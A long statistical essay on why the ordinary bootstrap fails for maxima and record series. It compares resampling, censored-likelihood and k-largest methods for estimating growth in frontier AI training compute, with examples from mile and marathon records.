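P(θ − M > tθ/n) = (1 − t/n)^n → e^(−t)

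The scaled shortfall therefore follows a smooth exponential distribution in large samples, and the probability that it is exactly zero is zero.

In the bootstrap, M takes the place of θ and the largest resampled value, M*, takes the place of M. Each of the n draws misses M with probability 1 − 1/n, so

P(M* = M) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n → 1 − 1/e = 0.632

With 100 observations, a bootstrap resample includes the sample maximum with probability 0.634, so the bootstrap assigns a 63% chance to an error of exactly zero. According to *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017), a statistician's blog post, the bootstrap puts another 23% on the second most extreme observation, and the probabilities keep falling geometrically from there. These concentrations of probability remain as the sample grows.

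In large samples, a nominal 90% bootstrap upper bound for θ covers the truth only 75% of the time. The two largest observations account for 86% of the resampled maxima and the three largest for 95%, so the bootstrap's 90th-percentile error is the gap between the largest and third-largest observations. Adding this gap to M gives the upper bound. The gap is the sum of two smaller gaps, one between the largest and second-largest observations and one between the second- and third-largest. In large samples, these two gaps and the true shortfall are independent exponential variables with the same mean, so the shortfall exceeds the sum of the two gaps with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, simulated the mirror-image problem, a lower bound for a minimum, and also found 75% coverage with 50, 100 and 400 observations.

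They also show that the bootstrap distribution does not converge to a fixed limit. Suppose θ = 1 and we want the probability that the scaled error exceeds t. In large samples the true probability is close to e^(−t), but the bootstrap estimate is close to e^(−(1+K)), where K is the number of other observations within t/n of the largest one. K is random, with an average of t. For t = 2 the correct probability is 0.14, but the bootstrap gives 0.37 if K is 0, 0.14 if K is 1 and 0.05 if K is 2. Because K stays random as the sample grows, two analysts with different samples from the same population can get different answers however much data they collect.

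Training compute has no known upper limit, but Bickel and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap also fails for maxima of unbounded distributions, including the Gumbel class. If the scatter is Gumbel with scale b, the resampled maximum is on average 0.46b below the observed one. Its standard deviation is typically about 0.8b, compared with 1.28b for the true sampling distribution.

Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, replied to Bickel and Freedman that resampling can still produce asymptotically valid intervals for an endpoint in some situations. The 75% calculation suggests a possible repair, because the error in coverage is known. A bound that uses the gap between the largest and the fifth-largest observation has coverage of 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. This works only if the density is roughly flat near the endpoint, as in the uniform distribution,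 and an analyst of AI models has no reason to expect that.

### From a maximum to a growth rate

Bickel and Freedman's result concerns a statistic that depends on one extreme observation. The slope fitted to the 63 models depends on all of them, because ordinary least squares computes it from sums over every point. The ordinary bootstrap is consistent for a slope fitted to many independently drawn points, so the uniform example alone is not enough to dismiss the 4x to 6x interval around Epoch AI's headline rate.

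The result does apply to the size of the current record, the running maximum on a given date, and growth measured between two records. It also affects top-N lines indirectly, because the cut-off for entering the top N is itself an extreme value. Trend-break dates raise a similar problem, because Epoch AI chooses the month that gives the best BIC, and a few models can move that choice by a year. With the AlphaGo models included, the estimated break is January 2018, which is the last month of the published interval of December 2016 to January 2018.

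Even if every statistic were smooth, it would still be a problem that the chosen models depend on one another and that the set of them is fixed. How much these problems matter depends on what the analyst resamples.

### Resampling the chosen models

The simplest procedure is to pick the frontier models first and then resample only those, as Epoch AI apparently did with its 63 top-10 models. In a comparison of Chinese models with the rest of the world, Epoch AI narrowed each group to its rolling top 10, searched for trend breaks and fitted lines, and then "bootstrapped this entire process" 1,000 times. The order of the description suggests that "this entire process" means only the search and the fit. If so, the interval covers uncertainty about the break but not about which models belong to the frontier.

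With strict records, the procedure produces intervals that are far too narrow. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points, so no resample can give a rate outside the range of those slopes. For the four models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in the first table, that range is about 3.5x to 4.5x a year. The linear drift model implies far more uncertainty. The running maximum has a standard deviation of 1.28b at each end of the period, so over five years the yearly growth rate in natural logs has a standard deviation of about 0.36b. One standard deviation either side of 4.3x is 3.1x to 5.9x with b at 0.9, and 2.3x to 8.2x with b at 1.8. Even these ranges would miss the true rate about one time in three.

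A larger N helps because the cut-off moves less when one giant run appears. Under Gumbel scatter in a settled series, the variance of the Nth-largest model so far is

b² × (1/N² + 1/(N+1)² + 1/(N+2)² + ...)

The cut-off has a standard deviation of 1.28b if it is set by the record, 0.47b if it is set by the fifth-largest model and 0.32b if it is set by the tenth-largest. When the cut-off is high for a while, every model that qualifies during that time is large. These shared fluctuations last about b/g years, but resampling the qualifying models one by one treats them as independent.

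The published interval omits random variation in the top-10 cut-off. By a rough calculation, over seven years this adds a standard deviation of about 5% to the yearly growth factor if b is 0.9, and 13% if b is 1.8. The published 10th and 90th percentiles, 3.74x and 4.62x, correspond to a standard deviation of about 8%. Combining the two sources of error widens the range to 3.7x–4.7x if b is 0.9 and 3.4x–5.1x if b is 1.8, so the published interval is too narrow but still useful. Epoch AI's comparison with China provides a check because it also reports results for the top-1 rule. Outside China, the largest models have grown 4.2x a year since late 2021, against 4.8x for the top 10, a gap consistent with this much uncertainty.

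Some published intervals are also labeled inconsistently. In the May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, the appendix describes the bootstrap quantiles as 80% intervals, but the table headings call them 90% intervals. The range of 3.1x to 7.3x for top language models since 2020 is labeled 90% in the main text and 80% in the summary. If 80% is right, a 90% interval would run from about 2.8x to 8.3x.

### Resampling every model

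A more thorough procedure resamples the whole database and reapplies the selection rule to each resample, so the set of frontier models varies. De Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, did the same for statistics computed from the largest observations in a sample. They resampled the full data and selected the large values again each time, because resampling only the values already selected did not seem to randomize them enough.

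The bootstrap fails for a frontier of strict records just as it does in the uniform example. Any given record is missing from 37% of the resamples. If there are ten records, all ten appear in only about 1% of resamples (0.632¹⁰). When a record is missing, smaller models that it had blocked become records, as happened when Sevilla and colleagues removed AlphaGo Zero. The resampled frontier can never rise above the observed one, so the procedure simulates histories in which some of the largest models are missing but none in which a larger model appears.

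Grok 4 or Grok 3 would hold the current record in 86% of bootstrap resamples, and Epoch AI's estimates for the two differ by less than 10%. The bootstrap would therefore show very little uncertainty in the size of the record. In the settled drift model, the resampled running maximum varies only about two-thirds as much as the true one, so bootstrap intervals for growth between two dates are about a third too narrow.

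Duplicates distort top-N rules because a very large model drawn twice takes two of the N places. When N is ten, the top ten of a typical resample contains only six or seven different models. The analyst can count each model once, but the resample then has about a third fewer models than the real series.

The procedure improves as N grows because the tenth-largest value depends less on any single model than the largest does. De Haan and Zhou prove that resampling the whole dataset and reselecting the largest observations is consistent for a common estimator of tail shape, if the number of large observations it uses grows without limit while their share of the sample shrinks to zero. Ten models at a time is far from that limit. Their theorem also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a database of growing models violates that assumption.

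### Resampling residuals

The third procedure resamples residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the fitted line. It keeps the line and the release dates, assigns each date a residual drawn with replacement, and refits. This preserves the trend, which resampling whole models does not always do when most of the data come from a few years.

If the analyst applies the residual bootstrap to the selected frontier models, it has the same flaw as the first procedure. The simulated series also need not obey the selection rule, so a supposed record can be smaller than the previous one, or a supposed top-10 model can rank fifteenth. The residuals are not interchangeable either, because a model qualified only if it was large relative to earlier models.

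The bootstrap works much better when it is applied to every model and the record-holders are selected again in each simulated dataset. In the running example, only about 26 models effectively compete for the record on any date, because the trend makes older models uncompetitive. With 333 models, the size of Epoch AI's 2024 sample, the chance that the largest residual appears among 26 draws is about 8% rather than 63%, so a single outlier no longer dominates the simulated records. The trend therefore makes the resampling similar to the m-out-of-n bootstrap described below.

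The improved method assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the spread stays constant, but the distribution of compute has varied considerably from year to year. The method also cannot simulate a model further above the trend than the largest residual in the data. Releases from the same company or year may deviate from the trend in similar ways, and shuffling the residuals removes any such correlation.

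### Drawing fewer observations

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m observations from a sample of n. The chance that the largest one appears in the resample is then

1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

A resample of m = 20 from n = 100 observations includes the sample maximum with probability 0.18, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary bootstrap. Fukuchi proved that for the extremes of independent observations the bootstrap is consistent if and only if m/n tends to zero. The resample size m must still increase with n, but more slowly. The method works because the full sample approximates the population well when the resample is much smaller. The sample's top few values seldom appear in the resample, so they no longer account for most of the distribution of its maximum.

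A sample of 20 has larger errors than a sample of 100, so the analyst has to shrink the results. The rescaling uses a factor τ_n, which describes how fast the error falls with sample size. If T_n is the estimate from all the data and q(p) is the p-quantile of τ_m × (T_m* − T_n) over the resamples, the interval is

T_n − q(1 − α/2)/τ_n to T_n − q(α/2)/τ_n

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. For the maximum of a uniform sample τ_n = n, so the analyst divides the errors from samples of 20 by five. For an average τ_n = √n, and the divisor would be 2.2.

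Bickel and colleagues report the coverage of their lower bound in 2,000 simulated datasets for each sample size. The nominal level was 90%.

| Observations (n) | Ordinary bootstrap | Larger m | Smaller m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 78% (m = 30) | 82% (m = 16) |
| 100 | 75% | 82% (m = 40) | 87% (m = 16) |
| 400 | 75% | 86% (m = 80) | – |

Smaller resamples gave better coverage, but none reached 90%. Bickel and colleagues also tried extrapolating from two values of m, which improves results where the ordinary bootstrap works. Here it usually made coverage worse, with 70% at n = 50 for the larger resamples.

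For smooth statistics, where the method isn't needed, they prove that it is less efficient than the ordinary bootstrap. Dalitz and Lögler (2025), who describe a software package for these methods in *moonboot*, tested it on a simple average and found that it matched the ordinary bootstrap only with about 2,000 observations or more and a lucky choice of m. For a slope through 63 models, replacing the ordinary bootstrap with this method would lose precision without addressing either the dependence or the fixed membership.

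### Choosing m

The theory permits any m that grows more slowly than n, but it doesn't specify which m to use for a sample of, say, 100 observations. Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, studied a rule that chooses m from the data, and applied it to confidence bounds for extremes. As Dalitz and Lögler implement it, the rule tries a sequence of sizes, each about three-quarters of the one before. For 63 observations these are 63, 48, 36, 27, 20 and so on. It then picks the size at which the rescaled bootstrap distribution changes least between that size and the next, on the reasoning that a distribution close to its limit no longer depends on m.

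Dalitz and Lögler ran 10,000 simulations for each of four estimators, including the maximum of a uniform sample. With Bickel and Sakov's rule for choosing the resample size m, coverage approached the nominal 95% as the samples grew. Götze and Račkauskas's rule performed about as well but took much longer to compute. A third rule, which looks for the range of m where the interval's endpoints are most stable, never approached 95% coverage. For one estimator, its coverage stayed near 70% even in large samples because the rule chose an m that was a constant share of the sample size n.

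The factor τ_n is another source of error. The package can estimate it from how the spread of the resampled values shrinks as m grows, but the estimate depends on the range of m tried. For the maximum of 100 uniform observations, whose error falls as 1/n, one reasonable range gave an exponent of 0.68 instead of 1, and another gave 0.96. With m = 20, an exponent of 0.68 would lead the analyst to divide by 3 instead of 5, making the interval two-thirds too wide. Dalitz and Lögler recommend working out the factor separately, for instance by simulating from a model.

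### Subsampling and blocks of time

Subsampling draws the m observations without replacement, so no model can appear twice. The largest of 100 then appears in a subsample of 20 with probability 0.20, almost the same as before. Politis and Romano, who introduced the method in 1994, showed that it needs hardly any assumptions, including smoothness, as long as the suitably rescaled error has a limiting distribution. However, it converges more slowly. In one of their examples the error in coverage falls at best as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

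Both m-out-of-n methods require an estimate that gets closer to a fixed target as n increases. The record in log compute has no fixed target because it keeps rising as models accumulate. With Gumbel scatter, the record's standard deviation also stays at 1.28b however many models there are, so τ_n does not grow. Dalitz and Lögler give an example of ignoring the requirement. They estimated a mean using only the first observation, so the estimate never improved with more data, and the nominal 95% intervals covered the true mean 52% of the time.

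For growth between two dates, the sample size that matters is the number of years. Doubling the number of models per year doesn't change the uncertainty of the running maximum, but doubling the length of the period halves the uncertainty of the yearly growth rate. An analyst could therefore resample stretches of time with the moving block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive observations. Fukuchi proved that it is consistent for extremes of a wider class of dependent series than the ordinary bootstrap is, again only if m/n tends to zero. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, so the analyst has to remove the trend first.

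Fluctuations last b/g years, or between eight months and 1.3 years, so the period since 2020 contains only five to ten separate stretches. That is too few for any block method to give a precise interval. The frontier series therefore holds little independent information for its number of models.

Another option is to divide the period into blocks and keep the largest model of each. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2024) proves that resampling these maxima is consistent if the blocks do not overlap, even when the observations depend on one another. If the blocks overlap, as when the largest model of the past 12 months is recorded every month, the naive bootstrap fails even for independent data. The paper fixes this by rearranging the overlapping maxima in a circular pattern before resampling. A running maximum overlaps even more, because each value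 depends on the entire past, so this theory does not justify resampling its points as if they were separate observations. Taking the largest model of each quarter since 2020 would give 27 blocks, but the theory requires large blocks, and at 20 releases a year each quarter has only five models.

### Bootstrapping estimates of the tail

Analysts also need the shape of the upper tail, which determines how large the next record is likely to be. Extreme value theory summarises this shape in one number, the extreme value index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for the Gumbel class and negative for distributions with a ceiling. Estimators of the index use either all observations above a high threshold or the largest observation in each block of data.

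De Haan and Zhou studied the threshold and block methods under the ordinary n-out-of-n bootstrap. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, of which the estimator used the largest 1,000, they compared the bootstrap errors with the true estimation errors. A standard test for equal distributions did not reject equality for the threshold method (p = 0.58), but it did for the block method, with a p-value of practically zero.

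The block result is compatible with Bücher and Staud's because the two analyses resample different things. Bücher and Staud resample the block maxima, while de Haan and Zhou resample the raw observations and form new blocks, which changes the grouping that the original estimate depended on. The regrouping shifts all the resampled estimates by a common amount, so their centre is wrong but their spread is right. An analyst can still use the standard deviation of the resampled estimates. In simulations with 2,000 observations, it was close to the true value for both methods, even with only 100 resamples.

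Compute data are much scarcer. A tail estimate from the top tenth of 333 models would rest on 33 observations, most of them recent unless the analyst removed the trend. The bootstrap would describe the scatter of this estimate reasonably well, but it could not detect bias from a wrong trend.

### Simulating from a fitted model

A parametric bootstrap fits a probability model to the data, simulates new datasets from the fitted model, estimates the parameters again from each one, and takes a confidence interval from the percentiles of the new estimates. *Multicomponent stress strength reliability estimation for Pareto distribution based on upper record* (2019) uses this method for records from a power-law distribution, so each simulated dataset is a new set of records.

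For compute, the analyst would fit a trend, a scatter distribution and a yearly number of releases, and simulate every release, including the many that never reach the frontier. The analyst would then apply the published selection rule to each simulated history and fit the same line as the original analysis. The simulated frontiers have the right dependence between models, and their membership varies between simulations. They can also include models larger than any in the data, which resampling the observed models cannot produce.

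Simulation also reveals bias. In the start-up example, a line through the running maximum of the first five years gives about 6.8x a year, although typical models grow 4x. Resampling the models doesn't reveal this error, because the resampled rates scatter around 6.8x. A simulation with growth set to 4x would also return rates centred near 6.8x, and the analyst could correct for the difference.

All of this depends on the fitted model. Bickel and colleagues cite a general result by Putter and van Zwet that bootstrapping from a consistent estimate of the population works except in rare cases, but a consistent estimate of an extreme tail is hard to get. Epoch AI's data show how much the assumed tail matters. The scatter around its trend for all notable models has a standard deviation of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with one in the running example. A Gumbel distribution with that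 spread has b = 3.2 in natural logs, which implies an average record jump of about 26x. A normal distribution with the same spread implies jumps of roughly 4x to 5x when 25 to 100 models compete. Both would fit the middle of the data about equally well. The actual jumps since GPT-4 are much closer to the normal case, so a simulation with Gumbel scatter calibrated only on the overall spread would predict a far more erratic frontier than the real one. The fit therefore has to include the records and account for the analyst having selected them for being large.

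## Estimating a trend from records by likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the growth rate with the highest likelihood, which is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) of the observed data at that growth rate. A statistical model can also assign a probability to a release that set no record, so the calculation can account for the selection of record-holders, which least squares ignores.

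Engineers meet the same problem when they test the strength of materials. *Estimating hazard rates from δ-records in discrete distributions* describes a procedure in which they stress each unit only up to the lowest force that has broken an earlier one, so a breaking point appears in the data only when it is a new low. Suppose the first of ten beams breaks at 50 kilonewtons, the next three survive 50, the fifth breaks at 20, and the last five survive 20. The two breaking points average 35 kilonewtons, which is probably too low an estimate of mean strength because it leaves out the eight beams that survived. If strength follows an exponential distribution, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its mean is the total force applied to all ten beams divided by the number of breaks, or 320/2 = 160 kilonewtons. Samaniego and Whitaker studied estimates of this kind in *On Estimating Population Characteristics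 from Record-Breaking Observations* (1986).

### One factor for each release

For training compute, the model is again a steady trend plus independent scatter. Release i appears at date t_i, and its log compute is a + g × t_i plus the scatter. Let f be the density of the scatter, F(y) the probability that the scatter falls below y, x_i the log compute of a record-setting release, and r_i the standing record when release i appears. The likelihood is

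L = ∏ f(x_i − a − g × t_i) × ∏ F(r_i − a − g × t_i)

where the first product runs over the releases that set a record and the second over those that did not.

A record contributes the density of its value to the likelihood. For a release that set no record, the analyst may know only that it fell below the standing record, so it contributes the probability of doing so. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the analyst has a compute estimate for such a release, it can contribute its density instead, which is more informative.

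The first product raises the fitted line because the records lie high, while the second lowers it because that product shrinks whenever the line comes close to an unbeaten record. If the scatter is normal and the analyst drops the second product, maximising the likelihood gives a least-squares line through the records.

A wait without records can therefore be strong evidence. Suppose the scatter is Gumbel with a scale of 1 in natural logs, and the record stands 2 units above the trend line. Each release then has an 87% chance of failing to beat it, and ten releases in a row have a 26% chance of all failing. If the trend rises 4x a year, the same record is only 0.6 units above the line a year later. The chance that ten releases all fail is then 0.4%, so a year without a record makes a trend that steep much less plausible.

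### Smith's mile and marathon records

Tryfos and Blackmore's *Forecasting Records* (1985) dealt with attempts that all come from one fixed distribution. Richard Smith's *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood* (1988) allowed for a trend and fitted it to mile and marathon records using the censored likelihood. Smith compared a straight-line trend, a quadratic trend and an exponential approach to a limit, and tried both normal and extreme-value distributions for each year's best performance.

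Smith found steady linear improvement in the mile since 1931. The marathon was harder to interpret, with steady improvement until 1965 and only a slight gain in the record after that. The normal distribution fitted at least as well as the extreme-value distributions. He judged the short-term forecasts satisfactory but had serious reservations about using such fits to predict the long-term limits of performance.

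Later records supported the reservations, and the two events went opposite ways. The mile record fell to 3:43.13 in 1999 and then, Outside reports, stopped falling. It had dropped by about a third of a second a year since John Landy's 3:58.0 in 1954. At that pace it would have reached about 3:34 by 2026, but the record Josh Kerr set that year was 3:42.66.

Improvement in the marathon record, which had seemed to be levelling off, sped up after a long pause. Belayneh Dinsamo ran 2:06:50 in April 1988, the year of Smith's paper, and that time was still the record ten years later, according to Marathon Handbook's *Breaking Barriers in the Marathon* (1998). By 2026 Sebastian Sawe had run 1:59:30, so the record had fallen by an average of about 12 seconds a year since Dinsamo's run.

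A refit of Smith's model to newer data also gave an inaccurate forecast. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* (2014) used the best time of each year from 1988 to 2014, a period with 10 records. A straight line with normal errors ran below the records, whereas Smith's model with Gumbel scatter followed them closely. Smith's model forecast that the best time of the year would drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the record might do so a few years earlier. Sawe ran under two hours at least four years before that window opened.

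Other methods did no better. Downey (2023) extrapolated the record speed since 1970 in a straight line and predicted a two-hour marathon in 2036. Liu and Schutz's 1998 exponential model had an ultimate limit of 2:00:43, according to Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*, and Kelvin Kiptum beat it in 2023. The likelihood corrects for selection, but it can't predict a change in the trend itself, and a new kind of running shoe in 2017 may have caused one here.

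### What a count of records reveals

The simplest use of this approach needs no compute values. Suppose a series of 100 releases contains 12 records. Without a trend, we would expect 5.2 records, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Twelve is 3.6 standard deviations above that, so there is almost certainly a trend.

Under the linear drift model with Gumbel scatter, the expected count is the sum of the record rates p_1 to p_100 given earlier. It is 12.3 if the drift per release is 0.1b, where b is the scale, and 12 if the drift is 0.0965b. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation of the count at this drift is 3.1. Other runs of the same process would often produce between 9 and 15 records, giving estimates from 0.06b to 0.13b.

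The number of records does not determine b, because the record rate depends only on the ratio of drift to scatter. With 20 releases a year, a drift of 0.0965b per release gives a yearly trend of 1.93b, which is growth of 5.7x a year if b is 0.9 and 32x a year if b is 1.8. The analyst also needs the sizes of the records, because the average jump between records is an estimate of b.

The count also depends on which releases the analyst includes. If the same 12 records occurred among 1,000 releases over the same five years, chance alone would account for 7.5 of them. The implied trend would fall from 1.93b to about 1.3b a year, or from 5.7x to 3.2x with b at 0.9. For AI, it is unclear whether to count every notable model or only those from the few labs that could have set a record.

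### Fitting the records without counting the attempts

In sport, too, nobody knows how many attempts were serious. Adam and Tawn (2016), in *Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods*, avoid the count by treating the best performances as a Poisson process, in which independent events arrive at random at a rate that may change over time. Translated from fastest times to largest models, with a Gumbel tail, the likelihood is

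L = ∏ (1/b) × e^(−(r_i − u(t_i))/b) × exp(−∑ ∫ e^(−(r_i − u(t))/b) dt)

Here r_i is the log compute of the i-th record and t_i is its date. The level u(t) is the log compute that releases exceed once a year on average at date t. The first product gives the rate at which a model of each record's size appears at that record's date. The last factor is the probability that no larger model appeared while each record stood. Its integral runs from the date of that record to the date of the next, or to the end of the data for the latest record.

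Non-record releases no longer appear individually in the likelihood. But u(t) rises with entry as well as with typical growth, so its slope is frontier growth.

This trial on AI data starts with GPT-4 as the standing record and fits the four records since then, from GPT-4 Turbo to Grok 4. GPT-4 Turbo dates from November 2023 and Grok 3 from February 2025. The other dates and the compute estimates are those given earlier. The next table shows the maximum-likelihood results under three assumptions.

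| Assumption | Growth a year | Scale b |
|---|---|---|
| No larger run between Grok 4 and September 2026 | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| The data end on the day of Grok 4's release | about 6x | 0.9 |
| As in the first row, with growth fixed at 4x | 4x | 0.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the fourteen months after Grok 4, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Growth between GPT-4 and Grok 4 was 3.9x a year, so 6x looks too high. The fit reaches 6x by treating GPT-4 as unusually large for its date, so the trend starts lower and climbs faster. Ending the series on a record also tends to raise the estimated rate.

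Even the estimate in the first row is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval contains every growth rate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it includes no growth and extends up to about 6x a year. If there were no growth, GPT-4 would have to be an unremarkable model and the later records would have to be a start-up effect. Including records from before 2023 would rule that out, but only if we assume that the trend has been steady for longer. The 1.92 rule is also only approximate with four records.

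Adam and Tawn similarly concluded from sports records that useful inference needs independent information about the underlying trend. For the women's 1500 m and 3000 m from 1972 to 1992, they had the best time of every year as well as the records, and the records improved faster than the average annual best. From the records alone, they could tell that there was a trend, but not how much of the improvement was due to it. For the men's 400 m freestyle, where annual bests were hard to find, they used the times of Olympic gold medallists instead.

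The third row of the table applies this remedy to AI. All notable models grew 4.1x a year up to May 2024, and with the slope fixed near that rate, only b and the height of the line have to be estimated from the records. The log-likelihood is just 0.7 below its maximum, so the records are compatible with 4x growth. The estimate of b, 0.9, depends on ordinary models and the frontier growing equally fast, which is doubtful for the years since 2023.

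A different records-only model gives the same growth estimate as the first row. Terpstra's *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* ignores the attempts and models only the chance that the record is broken and the size of the improvement. Since GPT-4 there have been four records in three and a half years, with an average jump of 0.80 in natural logs, and multiplying the rate by the average jump again gives 2.5x a year. This model may describe leading AI labs better than random draws do, because a lab that knows the current record can aim just past it.

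### Where AI data strain the assumptions

A leading model of unknown compute should contribute neither factor to the censored likelihood, because it may have set a record. Oceanographers have a similar gap when a tide gauge fails during a storm. *Estimating Extreme Wave Surges in the Presence of Missing Data* (2025) treats the highest recorded value in an incomplete period as a lower limit on the true maximum. By the same reasoning, the true record for 2026 is at least 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Using this value as a lower limit avoids the choice between the first two rows of the table, but makes the interval even wider.

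The likelihood assumes a constant spread. Adam and Tawn kept the spread and tail shape of their distributions fixed, partly because they had too little data to reveal a change. For compute, a change would matter a great deal. Suppose typical models grow 4x a year with 20 releases a year, and the spread b halves from 1.8 to 0.9 over five years as the leading labs converge on similar budgets. The record would fall from about 360 times the typical model to about 10 times, and the frontier would grow only 2x a year. A fit with constant b would give a slow trend, although typical models were still growing 4x a year.

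The likelihood also treats releases from different labs as independent, which they are not. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* extends the method to dependent observations and to shifts in the mean, with Olympic high-jump records as the example. The likelihood then contains integrals over all the unseen attempts, which the method approximates by simulation. This suits AI in principle, but four or five records are too few to estimate a correlation between labs as well as a trend and a spread, so the analyst would have to assume a value for the correlation.

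Checking the fit is harder than with ordinary data because most of the residuals are censored too. Adam and Tawn use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. They also simulate many record histories from the fitted model, drawing first the date of the next record and then its size, and check that the real history lies within the simulated range. Almost any history would pass this second check for AI, because there are so few records.

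Nobody appears to have published a censored-record likelihood for AI training compute. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a post that explains the theorem behind the three limiting distributions as a tool for forecasters, is the closest related work. Jaime Sevilla, the first author of the 2022 compute study, provided its starting idea, but the post does not fit a trend to records.

### The largest k models of each year

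Most of the uncertainty above comes from having so few records. The k-largest method uses more of the data by taking a fixed number of the top results from every period, whether or not any of them was a record. For a Gumbel tail, and with z_1 to z_k as the log compute of a year's k largest models in descending order, the likelihood of that year is

exp(−e^(−(z_k − u)/b)) × ∏ (1/b) × e^(−(z_j − u)/b)

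The first factor is the probability that no other model exceeded the smallest of the k models, and it takes the place of the non-record releases used before. The product that follows has one factor for the size of each of the k models. The level u changes from year to year along the trend, and the likelihoods for each year are multiplied together. Within a single year, the best estimate of b is the average amount by which the k models exceed the smallest of them, with the smallest itself counted as zero.

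Using the ten largest models of each year instead of only the largest gives a much more precise trend. If b is known to be 0.9, the estimate of a year's level has a standard deviation of 1.15 in natural logs with one model and 0.29 with ten. For a line fitted through the seven yearly levels from 2020 to 2026, the uncertainty in the yearly growth factor would be about 24% with one model a year and about 6% with ten. These uncertainties assume that the models are independent, and they would be larger if shocks affected several models at once.

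Mabe and Smith (2026), in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, show how the method behaves on real data. They asked whether Ruth Chepngetich's winning time of under 2 hours 10 minutes at the 2024 Chicago Marathon was implausibly fast. They took the 20 best women's times from each Chicago Marathon since 1998 (there was no race in 2020) and calculated the probability that the 2024 winner would run under 2 hours 10 minutes, using only the times from earlier years. The next table gives some of their results.

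| Trend | 5 best times a year | 10 best | 20 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Change of slope in 2016 | 9.7% | 25% | 31.5% |

Going from 5 times a year to 20 raised the probability about threefold, with most of the increase between 5 and 10. Changing the shape of the trend raised it more than twentyfold. With 10 times a year, moving the change to 2013 lowered the probability from 25% to 6.9%. Mabe and Smith found strong evidence that the slope changed, but not that it changed in 2016 in particular, and they saw no reason to dispute the record.

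Choosing k for AI involves the same compromise. A small k wastes data, while a large one includes models unrelated to the frontier, whose spread may differ. The formula holds only for the upper tail, and ten models a year is about the top tenth of the notable ones but would be half of a list of 20 serious contenders. Unlike marathon times, which are all set on one day, AI models are released throughout the year. A model released in December has had almost a year's more growth than one released in January, so the analyst should let u rise within the year.

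Unlike the top-N rule, the k-largest method ranks each model against its contemporaries rather than against all earlier models. It therefore selects the same number of models each year and has no start-up effect. Growth in the number of releases still raises u.

This method requires compute estimates for nearly all of each year's largest models. Epoch AI's database nearly meets this requirement through 2024. For 2025 and 2026, several of the true top ten are probably missing, so the tenth-largest known model is smaller than the true tenth-largest. A fit that ignored this would underestimate both the levels for those two years and the growth rate. The analyst could stop at 2024 or treat the 2025 and 2026 levels as lower limits, as in the wave-surge study.

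## From a growth rate to a forecast interval

Extrapolating a growth rate also compounds its uncertainty. Epoch AI's headline rate of 5x a year has a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over four years, compute would grow 256x at the low end, 625x at the headline rate and 1,296x at the high end, so the largest training run four years from now seems predictable to within a factor of about 2.4 of the central estimate. That is tighter than many estimates for existing models. The range is narrow because it covers only uncertainty in the slope of the trend line, not the scatter around the line or changes in the trend.

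Individual models lie well off the trend line. Epoch AI checked its fits by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the trend to nine-tenths of the models and predicts the rest. For top-10 models without the AlphaGo systems, the best continuous fit had a mean squared error of 0.51 in log₁₀ units, so a typical model missed the line by 0.71 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5. A 90% range for a single frontier model is therefore about a factor of 15 each way, before adding any uncertainty from extrapolation. The sample goes back to 2010, so recent models may scatter less.

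The slope also matters more than the four-year calculation suggests, because a least-squares line pivots around the middle of its data. If the data span six years, a date four years past the end is seven years from the middle, and growth of 4x instead of 5x per year lowers the line there by a factor of 4.8. Forecasters can avoid this by starting from the latest record, but if that record was unusually large or small, the error carries over into the forecast.

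### Temporary and lasting deviations

The linear drift model treats every deviation from the trend as temporary. A very large run this year does not affect next year's scatter, so the forecast error from scatter is the same after one year as after ten. In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent because log compute changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Farmer and Lafond used this model to forecast the cost of technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016).

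The error has two parts. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation s, their variances add up to s²t over t years. The forecaster must also estimate the average yearly change from m past years. The variance of that estimate is s²/m, and extrapolating it for t years multiplies the variance by t². The total is

error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

If s is 0.7 in natural logs, a typical year's growth differs from the average by a factor of two. With six years of data and a four-year horizon, the variance is 0.49 × (4 + 2.67) = 3.27 and the standard deviation is 1.81. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, a factor of e^2.97, or about 20. If the forecaster estimates s from the same six years, Student's t distribution should replace the normal, and the factor rises to 38.

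The four-year factor depends heavily on s. It is 5.5 when s is 0.4 and about 250 when s is 1.3. The record is a poor basis for estimating s. It was flat in 2024, rose tenfold in 2025, and had not risen again by September 2026, so the standard deviation of its yearly change in natural logs is about 1.3. But the linear drift model with b at 0.9 and growth of 4x a year also gives 1.3, although no shock in that model is permanent. The record stays flat and then jumps, and fitting a random walk to it would wrongly treat the jumps as permanent shocks.

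Compute probably has both temporary and lasting deviations from its trend. The deviation from a single large run is partly temporary, as with AlphaGo Zero, whose lead lasted only until typical models caught up. Deviations in the capacity behind the runs last longer, because a lab that buys a million chips still has them the next year. The growth rate of the chip supply also seems to shift for long periods. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since.

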